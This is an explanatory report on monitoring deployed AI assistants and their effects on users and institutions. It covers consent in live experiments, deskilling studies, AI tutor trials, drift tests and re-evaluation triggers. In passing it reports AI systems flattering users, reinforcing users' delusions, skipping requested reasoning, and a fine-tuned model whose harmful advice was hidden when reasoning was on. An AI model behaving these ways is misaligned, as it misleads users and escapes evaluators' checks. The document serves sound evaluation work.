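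A developer also can't reliably keep vulnerable people out of a live experiment. The only entry requirement in Facebook's paper was that people viewed the site in English. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal planning, a test on 100,000 people would include about 150 users at risk. To screen them out, the developer would have to scan everyone's conversations, and its detector would still miss some users at risk and wrongly exclude many other people. A full release would reach a hundred times as many users at risk, so this objection is strongest against tests that expose people to something they would not otherwise have encountered.

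The benefit to society that is supposed to justify experimenting on users depends on publishing the results. A company that finds its assistant makes people lonelier can keep that finding to itself, as Facebook did with its research on Instagram. A developer that wants credit for producing public knowledge should register the test beforehand and commit to publishing the result.

### Alternatives and safeguards

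| Approach | Validity | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Standing opt-in panel | Volunteers may differ from other users and know that someone is studying them | Low, since members are willing and can leave |
| Paid abstention | Measures the effect of having an assistant at all, but misses people who refuse to give it up | High, since people lose a tool they use |
| Disclosure afterwards | Users behave naturally during the test | Users can't refuse beforehand, and some never get the message |
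| Independent review board | Can improve the design, but delay may make the result out of date | Mostly on researchers |
| Stopping rule | An early stop leaves a less precise estimate | Reduces harm to users, if the developer measures the right harm |

Researchers can learn a great deal about persuasion from people who have consented, although the Zurich team was right that paid volunteers may behave unusually. One study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomised 8,412 people from a paid online panel, who consented beforehand and received an explanation afterwards. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) consented to a study without learning whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

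General notice can work outside a panel too. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, researchers submitted AI-written papers to a scientific workshop with the organisers' cooperation. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI, though not which ones, and could decline to review them. The Zurich team could have proposed something similar to the moderators. The notice might have made users more suspicious, but that would have affected human and AI replies alike.

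Telling people about an experiment afterwards works best when researchers can still reach everyone who took part. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers warned participants beforehand about possible inaccuracies and corrected the false claims before participants left. On Reddit, by contrast, the first people to receive AI replies got no explanation for about five months, and some may have left the forum by then.

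Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who complained that organisations can take months to approve even "exempt" studies, which pose so little risk that they don't need full review. This is one person's experience, but a delay that long could outlast the version being tested. To avoid such delays, a board could approve a whole class of tests in advance. However, the Zurich researchers had cited a provision for group applications that left the details of each study open, and the moderators thought it invited abuse. Advance approval should therefore set firm limits and require a new review when the design changes.

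### A checklist for a less agreeable assistant

Suppose the developer wants to give 100,000 users a version of the assistant that disagrees more often when a user seems to be wrong. After three months, the developer will compare these users with others on how often they check answers and how often they hand over decisions. Several of the questions below come from the bioethicist Samia Hurst, who set out conditions for studies without consent in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025).

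| Question | Answer for this test |
|---|---|
| Would either version be acceptable for everyone? | Yes, if the new one stays polite and disagrees only for good reason. The current version may be the more harmful one. |
| Is the risk no greater than in daily life? | For most users, yes. Someone in crisis could take disagreement badly, so both versions should respond to a crisis in the same way. |
| Could a study with consent answer the question? | Partly. A panel should try the new version first, but volunteers may tolerate disagreement better than other users. |
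| Is the knowledge worth the imposition? | Yes, if the developer commits to publishing the result even if it is unwelcome. |
| Who can speak for the people affected? | The hospital group, for its staff and patients. The developer should leave it out unless it agrees. |
| What do users learn, and when? | A notice beforehand that some users will get a different style, with a way to opt out, and a full explanation afterwards with a chance to withdraw their data. |
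| Who reviews the plan? | People outside the product team, with the power to refuse. Any new use of personal data requires another review. |
| What stops the test? | A rise in unsafe responses or in complaints of distress. Fewer thumbs-up ratings alone should not stop it, because users may simply miss the flattery. |

Given these answers, the developer could reasonably run the test without asking each user for consent. If the developer also told the assistant to argue for particular political views to see how many users the assistant could convert, the developer would need volunteers, because it would have no legitimate reason to release that version to anyone.

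## Detecting changes in schools, hospitals and other institutions

The invented hospital group holds most of the evidence about how its work has changed around the assistant. A developer that analysed every conversation from the wards would see doctors ask for discharge letters and get them, but wouldn't learn that the hospitals had stopped teaching new doctors to write these letters or had halved the time allowed for checking one. Those decisions appear in rotas, training budgets and written procedures. Comparison with a holdout group of individual doctors wouldn't reveal them either, because doctors without the assistant work under the same new rules.

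AI sometimes affects people who aren't the ones using it. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching found that it can undermine learning and that students felt less motivated. These effects wouldn't show up in the students' own chats.

### Records that reveal institutional change

| Record | Possible sign of harm | Another explanation |
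|---|---|---|
| Errors in work without the tool | A rise, because staff have lost skill | Harder cases or less time for each |
| Override rate (how often staff change or reject the tool's output) | A fall, because staff have stopped checking | The output has improved |
| Appeals and complaints | A rise, because more decisions are wrong | Appealing has become easier |
| Staffing and training | Fewer people learn the task | Nobody needs the task any more |
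| Written rules | A check becomes optional | The check never caught anything |
| Link between a signal, such as an essay, and later performance | A weaker link, because AI can now produce the signal | Different people are applying |

Most of these records are easy to collect, but all are hard to interpret alone. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 letters a week and doctors correct serious errors in 100 of them. A year later, they correct only 40. If 40 drafts now contain a serious error, the assistant has improved. If 100 still do, 60 faulty letters go out every week. A senior doctor could tell the difference by rereading 200 randomly chosen approved letters. About 12 would contain serious errors in the second case, and none would in the first.

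### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it. They compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with those in the three months after. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the figures:

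| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

All 19 doctors were experienced. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for other differences between the procedures. Testing the software would not have revealed the fall, because the software was switched off.

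The main objection is that Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomisation, so the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review's search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after exposure to AI.

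A later Norwegian trial tested the question differently, by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

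| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients but still used it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital that plans to keep its software, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones if the software failed.

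The Norwegian result is also less certain than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two separate sets of cases gives about twice that number:

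n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the earlier formula for trials. Neither group reached 1,370 in any phase.

The Norwegian data also help answer the objection about patient mix. Doctors found polyps in about 56% of people under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, compared with 30% of people who came because of symptoms. The share of surveillance patients would therefore have to fall by more than 20 points to lower the overall rate by 6 points, and a clinic would easily notice such a shift in its records. The Polish finding is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it is too weak to justify giving up the software.

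### Application letters that stop informing employers

Institutions often judge people by signals. An employer can't directly observe whether an applicant is careful, but careful people are more likely to make the effort to tailor a letter to the job. Suppose half of all applicants are careful, and 80% of them tailor their letters, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 80% of tailored letters come from careful applicants. If a writing tool raises the shares who tailor their letters to 95% and 85%, only 53% of tailored letters come from careful applicants, so an employer who reads one learns almost nothing about whether the applicant is careful.

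In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs, gave subscribers on its higher plans a tool that writes a cover letter to fit the job description. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million letters from the months before and after. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations, and the gains were largest for people who had previously tailored their letters least.

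After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. It also affected letters people wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from letters written with it. Employers relied more on applicants' work history on the site, and its correlation with hearing back rose by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

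Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a different measure of tailoring on the same site and found that tailored letters had also stopped predicting whether the applicant would complete the job. This is stronger evidence that the letters had lost their value than employers' loss of trust in them, because employers might have stopped trusting a signal that still worked. They add that AI could improve matching where jobs are easier to find, by helping applicants explain which work suits them.

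Part of the fall may have another cause, since OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the website launched its tool. The signal had weakened within a month, but Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages within five months, though they consider this result preliminary.

Other institutions can run the same check on their records. Each term, a school can calculate how well marks for essays written at home predict marks in supervised exams. In the hospital group, senior doctors may have used discharge letters to judge whether a junior doctor had understood the case. Once the assistant drafts the letters, the senior doctors need another way to judge this, such as asking the junior doctor to explain the case aloud.

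### Three trials of AI tutors

In 2026 researchers published three randomised trials in which schools or universities gave students an AI tutor. The results ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their maths lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the goal, pairs of students worked with Gemini, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions in which students only sought a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, and that many teachers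 said they had moved from lecturing to helping pairs of students as they worked.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, where they could open an AI tutor with one click. They gained 0.06–0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other studies suggest they would have gained from Khan Academy without the tutor. The typical student sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

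In the third trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add the university's own AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

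| Trial | Who decided when to use the tutor | Use | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, as part of the lesson | 69% of students reached the 12-hour target | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Students, during compulsory practice | 96% tried it, mostly without much dialogue | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Maryland | Students, in their own time | About 15% tried it | −0.37 |

The Maryland result is hard to explain by students' use of the tutor alone. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that about 40% of the few students who tried the tutor used it only once, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of answering directly. If the tutor harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 / 0.15), which is hard to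 believe. Instructors with the tutor may have taught or graded differently, or chance may have produced much of the gap, since there were only 30 instructors.

The Sierra Leone estimate is uncertain too, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Control classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the gain includes any benefit from tablets and working in pairs. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm designed and ran the exams. Students who were already strong in maths gained the most.

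The three trials also differ in country, age and subject, so they can't prove that the way schools used the tutor caused the different results. An experiment in Chile by Gallegos provides stronger evidence because it varied the use of a course assistant within one university. Encouraging students to use the assistant did not improve their midterm results, but teaching them how to learn with it raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

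*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26–0.32 standard deviations, which is good evidence that an institution can adapt to AI in ways that benefit its students. Course evaluations did not detectably change, so a university that relied on them would have missed the improvement.

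A university can't judge a tutor's effect on learning by counting the questions students ask staff. One instructor in the trial reported fewer emails and office-hour visits, and students who used the Maryland tutor reported asking their instructors fewer questions. Yet learning apparently improved in the trial and may have declined with the Maryland tutor.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), she said the study had produced no clear findings, and the university is still holding off on a wider release. It can wait because its courses don't yet depend on the tutor.

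### A monitoring plan for the hospital group

The hospital group could monitor how it adapts to the assistant by scheduling a small amount of work without it, tracking four indicators, using one hospital for comparison and setting a review date.

Each month, every doctor who writes discharge letters would write one without the assistant. A colleague would check it before it went to the patient, and a senior doctor would later score it without knowing who wrote it. If 10% of letters contain a serious error at the start, the group would need about 680 letters per period to detect a rise to 15%, according to the formula above. With 230 doctors, it would collect 690 in a quarter. At ten minutes each, scoring them would take 115 hours. In practice, the group would need somewhat more letters, because letters by the same doctor tend to be similar.

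Doctors may take more care over a letter they know someone will score, so this test measures what they can do rather than what they usually do. Rereading a random sample of ordinary approved letters shows their usual work. The group should report results for whole hospitals and not rank individual doctors, because ranking would give doctors a reason to get secret help from the assistant.

Working without the tool is riskier for some other tasks. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients when they used AI and 31.9% when they didn't. A hospital that switched off such software to test its staff could miss polyps in some patients. It could test staff on recorded procedures instead.

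The comparison hospital would be the last of the group's eight to get the assistant. After a year, the results might look like this:

| Indicator | Seven hospitals with the assistant | Comparison hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in unaided letters | 10% → 16% | 10% → 12% |
| Serious errors in letters sent to patients | 10% → 6% | 10% → 12% |
| Days from discharge to letter | 4 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
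| Training in letter-writing per new doctor | 12 hours → 3 hours | 12 hours → 12 hours |

Errors rose by 2 points even without the assistant, perhaps because patients' cases became more complicated. Subtracting that increase leaves a loss of skill of about 4 points in the seven hospitals. But patients there are better off so far, because their letters arrive sooner and contain fewer errors. The group should record this benefit as carefully as the loss. It could reasonably keep the assistant and restore the training.

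If each of the four figures were based on 690 letters, the 4-point estimate would be unreliable, because its margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Four times as many letters would halve that margin, but the seven hospitals would need a year to collect them, and the group would need an equally large baseline. A local problem at the single comparison hospital could also distort the result.

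### Fast signs and slow reversals

| Change | When the first sign could appear | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check drafts less carefully | Within weeks, in rereadings of approved letters | Fairly easy if the hospital restores time for checking |
| Employers stop trusting letters | Within a month on Freelancer.com | Hard, because no single employer can restore the signal |
| Experienced staff perform worse without the tool | Within three months in Poland | Perhaps easy, if the Norwegian result holds |
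| New staff never learn the task | At once in training records, but only after years in error rates | Very hard once the people who could teach it have left |

Suppose the hospital group stops training doctors to write letters. Each year, 20% of doctors leave and untrained ones replace them. Trained doctors make serious errors in 10% of the letters they write unaided, and untrained doctors in 25%. The average error rate would be 13% after one year and about 15% after two, so the quarterly test would probably not detect the change until the second year.

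Meanwhile, the group is losing its teachers. If 40 doctors could teach the task at the start and they leave at the same rate, 32 remain after one year, 26 after two and 20 after three. If the training needs at least 20 teachers, the group has about three years to restart it. If agreeing on a new course and organising it takes a year, the group would have to start by the end of the second year, when the error rates have only just become informative.

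The group should therefore hold its first full review within 18 months of the assistant's arrival. It should also require a separate review whenever a manager proposes to cut training or remove a check, because the proposal is visible long before any effect on patients.

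## Telling a changed model from changed users

A hospital group can often tell why an indicator changed, because a manager decided to cut training or drop a check, but the developer of the hypothetical assistant may see only the change. Suppose its classifiers show that problem conversations, in which the assistant served the user badly, rose from 1.7% to 2.35% of all conversations in a year. If an update caused the rise, the developer can restore the previous version. If new users caused it, they may need different safeguards. If existing users now rely on the assistant differently, restoring an old version may not help.

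After ruling out a change in the classifier, the developer can run four checks, starting with the one that requires the least from users.

| Check | Question | Rough time needed | Data from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Has the system changed? | Hours | None |
| Crossed replay | How much comes from the model, and how much from what people ask? | Days | A sample of old and new prompts |
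| Split by type of use | Has the mix of uses changed? | Days | A label for each conversation |
| Same users over time | Have individuals changed? | Months | Linked histories |

Changes to the model come first because they can cause the other changes. A new version that gives warmer personal advice may attract new users and lead existing ones to ask different questions.

### Fixed prompts on dated versions

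To check for model change, the developer sends the same prompts to the system at regular intervals and scores the answers the same way each time. Changes in users can't affect the scores, because the prompts stay the same. The developer should also send the prompts to a dated version, a copy of the model that the developer has promised not to alter. If only the current system's score moves, an update is the likely cause. If both scores move, the developer should suspect the serving software or the scoring.

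Outsiders can do this on a large scale. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). The timing of a change can also point to its cause. *ChatLog* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's scores moved in steps, once between March and April 2023 and again between June and July, which suggests that OpenAI had updated the model.

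In the best-known check of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the revised version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 skipped it and answered only yes or no, so the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4.

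Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model's capability, what it can do, differs from its behaviour, what it does in response to a prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability mostly intact. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could really tell them apart. The study's coding test had a similar flaw. It checked only whether GPT-4's output would run exactly as written, so the June version lost marks for adding text around the code.

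The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%. The critics probably found otherwise because they left out composites with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could recognise many of these easy composites and still identify most primes. The June version called almost every number composite, so it got nearly all the primes wrong. Its lower accuracy on the mixed set was therefore real, but may still have been a change in behaviour, since it no longer followed the instruction to reason.

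A developer can test whether a model has lost an ability by rewording the prompts. If another wording restores the score, the model can still do the task. But users who keep the old wording get worse answers, as the critics accept, so a change in behaviour can make a system less aligned even when the model has lost no ability.

### How much of a difference is noise

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so two runs of an unchanged model rarely get the same score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same version to show how much of a difference is noise. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 independent prompts, and 5% of them change from pass to fail or back between two such runs. The margin of error for the difference in scores is then:

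1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

A one-point fall after an update would be weak evidence of a change, but it would be wrong to report that nothing had changed, because a real fall that small could easily go unnoticed.

Kaplan also measured how sensitive such a test is by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI judge that scored the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. In an earlier run covering seven traits, the overall score did not change even though two traits clearly shifted, so the developer should report each trait separately.

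One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until that share reached 90%. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, and larger models may respond differently. Still, developers change reasoning settings after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, so they should run their fixed prompts with reasoning both on and off.

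### Testing the system that people use

Even a precise test can mislead if it is run on a different system from the one people use. Researchers usually send prompts through an API, an interface for software developers, because this is easy to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's API with its chat website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

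They also compared their October 2025 API results with another project's tests from August, which used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful ones. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the scoring is unlikely to explain the reversal. GPT-5's name in the API had not changed, but it referred to whichever version was the latest, so testers need dated versions.

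Before the US midterm elections, Anthropic and a group of testers disagreed about whether the choice of interface had affected Claude's test results. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated in an October sample from seven AI services. For Claude, the figure was one in three. Anthropic told NPR that the testers had partly used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the testers' reply that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's instructions on its website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. To resolve such a dispute,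 testers would need to ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publish both sets of answers.

Faults in the systems that serve a model can also lower the quality of its answers while its weights stay the same. Between August and early September 2025, three such faults at Anthropic intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

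In the worst hour, misrouting affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. A tester who sent every prompt in one session could therefore easily have reached only correct servers, even in the worst hour. The developer should spread its fixed prompts over many sessions and send them by the same route as users' messages.

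### Replaying old and new prompts

Even if the fixed prompts show that the model changed, users may have changed too. In a crossed replay, the developer takes one sample of prompts from before the change and another from after it, and runs each sample on both the old and new models. It should run all four combinations at the same time and score them the same way.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of the more capable DALL-E 3. One version automatically rewrote prompts, and the other was instructed not to. Participants had at least ten tries at reproducing a target picture. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and for the version of DALL-E 3 instructed not to rewrite them on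 both models. The table shows how much closer the resulting images came to the target than those DALL-E 2 made from its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the gain to the better model (0.0084 / 0.0164) and most of the rest to users adapting their prompts. But the split depends on which change is counted first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which could be due to chance, and the better model adds the remaining 0.0144, or 88%. The new prompts helped mainly when the new model ran them. A developer should therefore publish the results for all four combinations of model and prompts, or average the two orders, which here attributes about 70% of the gain to the model.

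A replay can also understate the model's role. Participants wrote prompts that were 24% longer for DALL-E 3. Because the researchers had assigned the models at random, the model must have caused most of this difference. Similarly, an update to the invented assistant could encourage people to hand over more decisions, and in a replay, the resulting harm would appear to come from their prompts.

The image generators treated each prompt separately, but in a conversation, people's later messages respond to earlier answers. Suppose a user suspects a partner of cheating. The old model agrees, and the user asks it to write a breakup message. The new model would have asked what evidence the user had. In a replay of the user's recorded messages, the request for a breakup message would follow that question without answering it, so the new model's next response would be poor evidence of how it treats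 real people.

The developer has several ways to deal with this problem:

- It can replay only opening messages, but would then miss problems that build up. In Kirgis and colleagues' website tests, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased. Their overall rates were similar, but a test of opening messages would have favoured GPT-4o.
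- It can keep the recorded conversation, including the old model's answers, and have each model write only the next reply. This makes the comparison fair, but the new model might never have led a user to that point.
- It can have a language model play the user and respond to each answer. Kirgis and colleagues did this, but they had not calibrated their simulated user on real conversations. In one test it kept chatting while claiming to be in an ambulance.
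- It can randomly assign real users to the old or new model, as in a staged rollout. This takes longer, but people respond to the answers they actually get.

A replay also requires the old prompts and the old model. At release, the developer could ask some users for permission to keep their opening messages, and still delete other conversations on schedule. Outsiders depend on the developer to keep old versions available. AI as Normal Technology reports that in 2023 OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only a few months.

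### Separating composition from behaviour

Suppose the fixed prompts show no meaningful change in the invented assistant. To explain the rise in problem conversations, the developer can then split them by type of use:

| Type of use | Share before | Share after | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 10% | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| All other use | 90% | 85% | 1% | 1% |
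| Total | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.35% |

The totals come from weighting each problem rate by its share of use:

Before: 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.70%

After: 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.35%

Personal advice became both more common and more likely to go wrong. To divide the rise of 0.65 percentage points between these two changes, the developer multiplies each one by the average value of the other factor:

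Composition: (15% − 10%) × (9% − 1%) = 0.40 points

Behaviour: 12.5% × (10% − 8%) = 0.25 points

The 9% is personal advice's average problem rate over the two periods, and the 12.5% is its average share of use. If the developer used only the starting values, composition would account for 0.35 points and behaviour for 0.20. The remaining 0.10 points exist only because both changed, and averaging splits them equally between the two.

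About 60% of the rise therefore comes from composition. The harm is still real, because at 50 million conversations a week, problem conversations have increased from 850,000 to 1,175,000. But a developer that knows the split can put most of its effort into improving personal advice instead of searching for a fault that affects all use.

In this calculation, "behaviour" refers only to a change in the problem rate within a category, which may itself be due to a change in the mix of requests in that category. Suppose relationship questions go wrong 12% of the time and other requests for personal advice 4%. If relationship questions grew from half of personal advice to three quarters, the problem rate would rise from 8% to 10%, even though the rate for each kind of request stayed the same. Narrower categories can reveal this, but if they are too narrow, each will contain too few problem conversations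 to measure its rate reliably.

Conversation labels also can't show why the mix of requests changed. If schools cut counselling and told pupils to ask the assistant instead, the developer would see more requests for personal advice but wouldn't know the schools had caused the increase unless it asked them.

### Comparing the same people over time

The rise from 8% to 10% could also come from newcomers. Suppose they now make up 40% of personal-advice conversations and have a problem rate of 13%, while existing users still have a rate of 8%. The combined rate is then 10%, although no individual has changed. If existing users' rate had risen from 8% to 10% while the model and their mix of questions stayed the same, it would be more likely that individual users had adapted.

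*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the Bing Copilot study by Hicke and Tomlinson, shows most clearly why changes within individual users need to be compared with changes across the population. Individuals changed only about a third as much as the population, because newcomers caused most of the shift. Messages per conversation even increased across the population while decreasing among moderately active users. The differences between occasional and frequent users were present early on and were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

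A developer that looked only at totals could easily have concluded that Copilot users were learning to do more with it. However, the study is weaker evidence that reliance stays constant, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured only broad features, such as sentence length and type of task. They also acknowledge that averages can hide individuals who change in different directions. Any updates Microsoft made to Copilot during those months could also have affected the results.

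They repeated the analysis on WildChat, the public dataset that the lock-in study used to look for falling diversity. WildChat's users most closely resembled the most active Copilot users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for similar Copilot users. Much of WildChat also consists of prompts built from identical templates, which look more like automated tasks than conversations. The share of requests that involved gathering information even moved in opposite directions, rising on Copilot from 12.7% to 19.2% and falling on WildChat from 22.7% to 11.3%, although WildChat covered a longer period. A developer should therefore be cautious about using WildChat as a baseline for ordinary users or as the source of "old prompts" for a replay.

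WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Several people may share an address and one person may have several, so WildChat is weaker evidence about individuals than the Copilot data, which identified people by account logins and cookies.

### An unexplained rise in Claude feedback

In the Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 within domains of use as well as overall. A change in the mix of domains, such as a shift from programming to personal topics, therefore can't account for the whole increase.

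The rise was steepest after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But Sharma and colleagues say the data don't support blaming any particular model. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The increase also seems to have begun before May, so those two releases are unlikely to be the only cause.

These findings are compatible with the Copilot study, because someone can keep asking for the same kinds of help, in messages of the same length, while accepting the answers less critically. The Claude analysis also didn't follow the same people through the year, so it couldn't distinguish such a change from the arrival of new raters.

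Anthropic could test whether the change came from the models by replaying opening messages from before and after May 2025 on both generations of Claude. If the newer models gave more disempowering answers to the same messages, they would probably be part of the cause. If they didn't, Anthropic could compare users who gave feedback throughout the year with those who began later. This would require linking each person's ratings over time and would leave out the many users who never rate a conversation.

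## Setting the triggers for a new evaluation

All of these checks take time or user data, so a developer needs a rule for when to run them. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which someone must test the system again. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as one of the field's open questions, so for now each developer must set its own triggers.

### Kinds of trigger

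| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | A full review every six months | Harm that becomes hard to reverse between reviews |
| Model change | Any update to the weights, instructions or tools | Changes in users while the system stays the same |
| Capability gain | A new model passes a test of hacking skill | Harm that needs no new ability |
| Incident | A death or a lawsuit | Slow harm that nobody notices or reports |
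| Shift in users or uses | Personal advice grows from 10% to 15% of conversations | The same people asking the same things but checking less |
| Measured threshold | Problem conversations rise by a third | Anything the developer doesn't measure |

A calendar date is the only one of these triggers that works when nobody has noticed anything, but it is slow. With a review every six months, an average of three months will pass before anyone looks for a harm that begins at a random time, and doctors can stop checking drafts within weeks.

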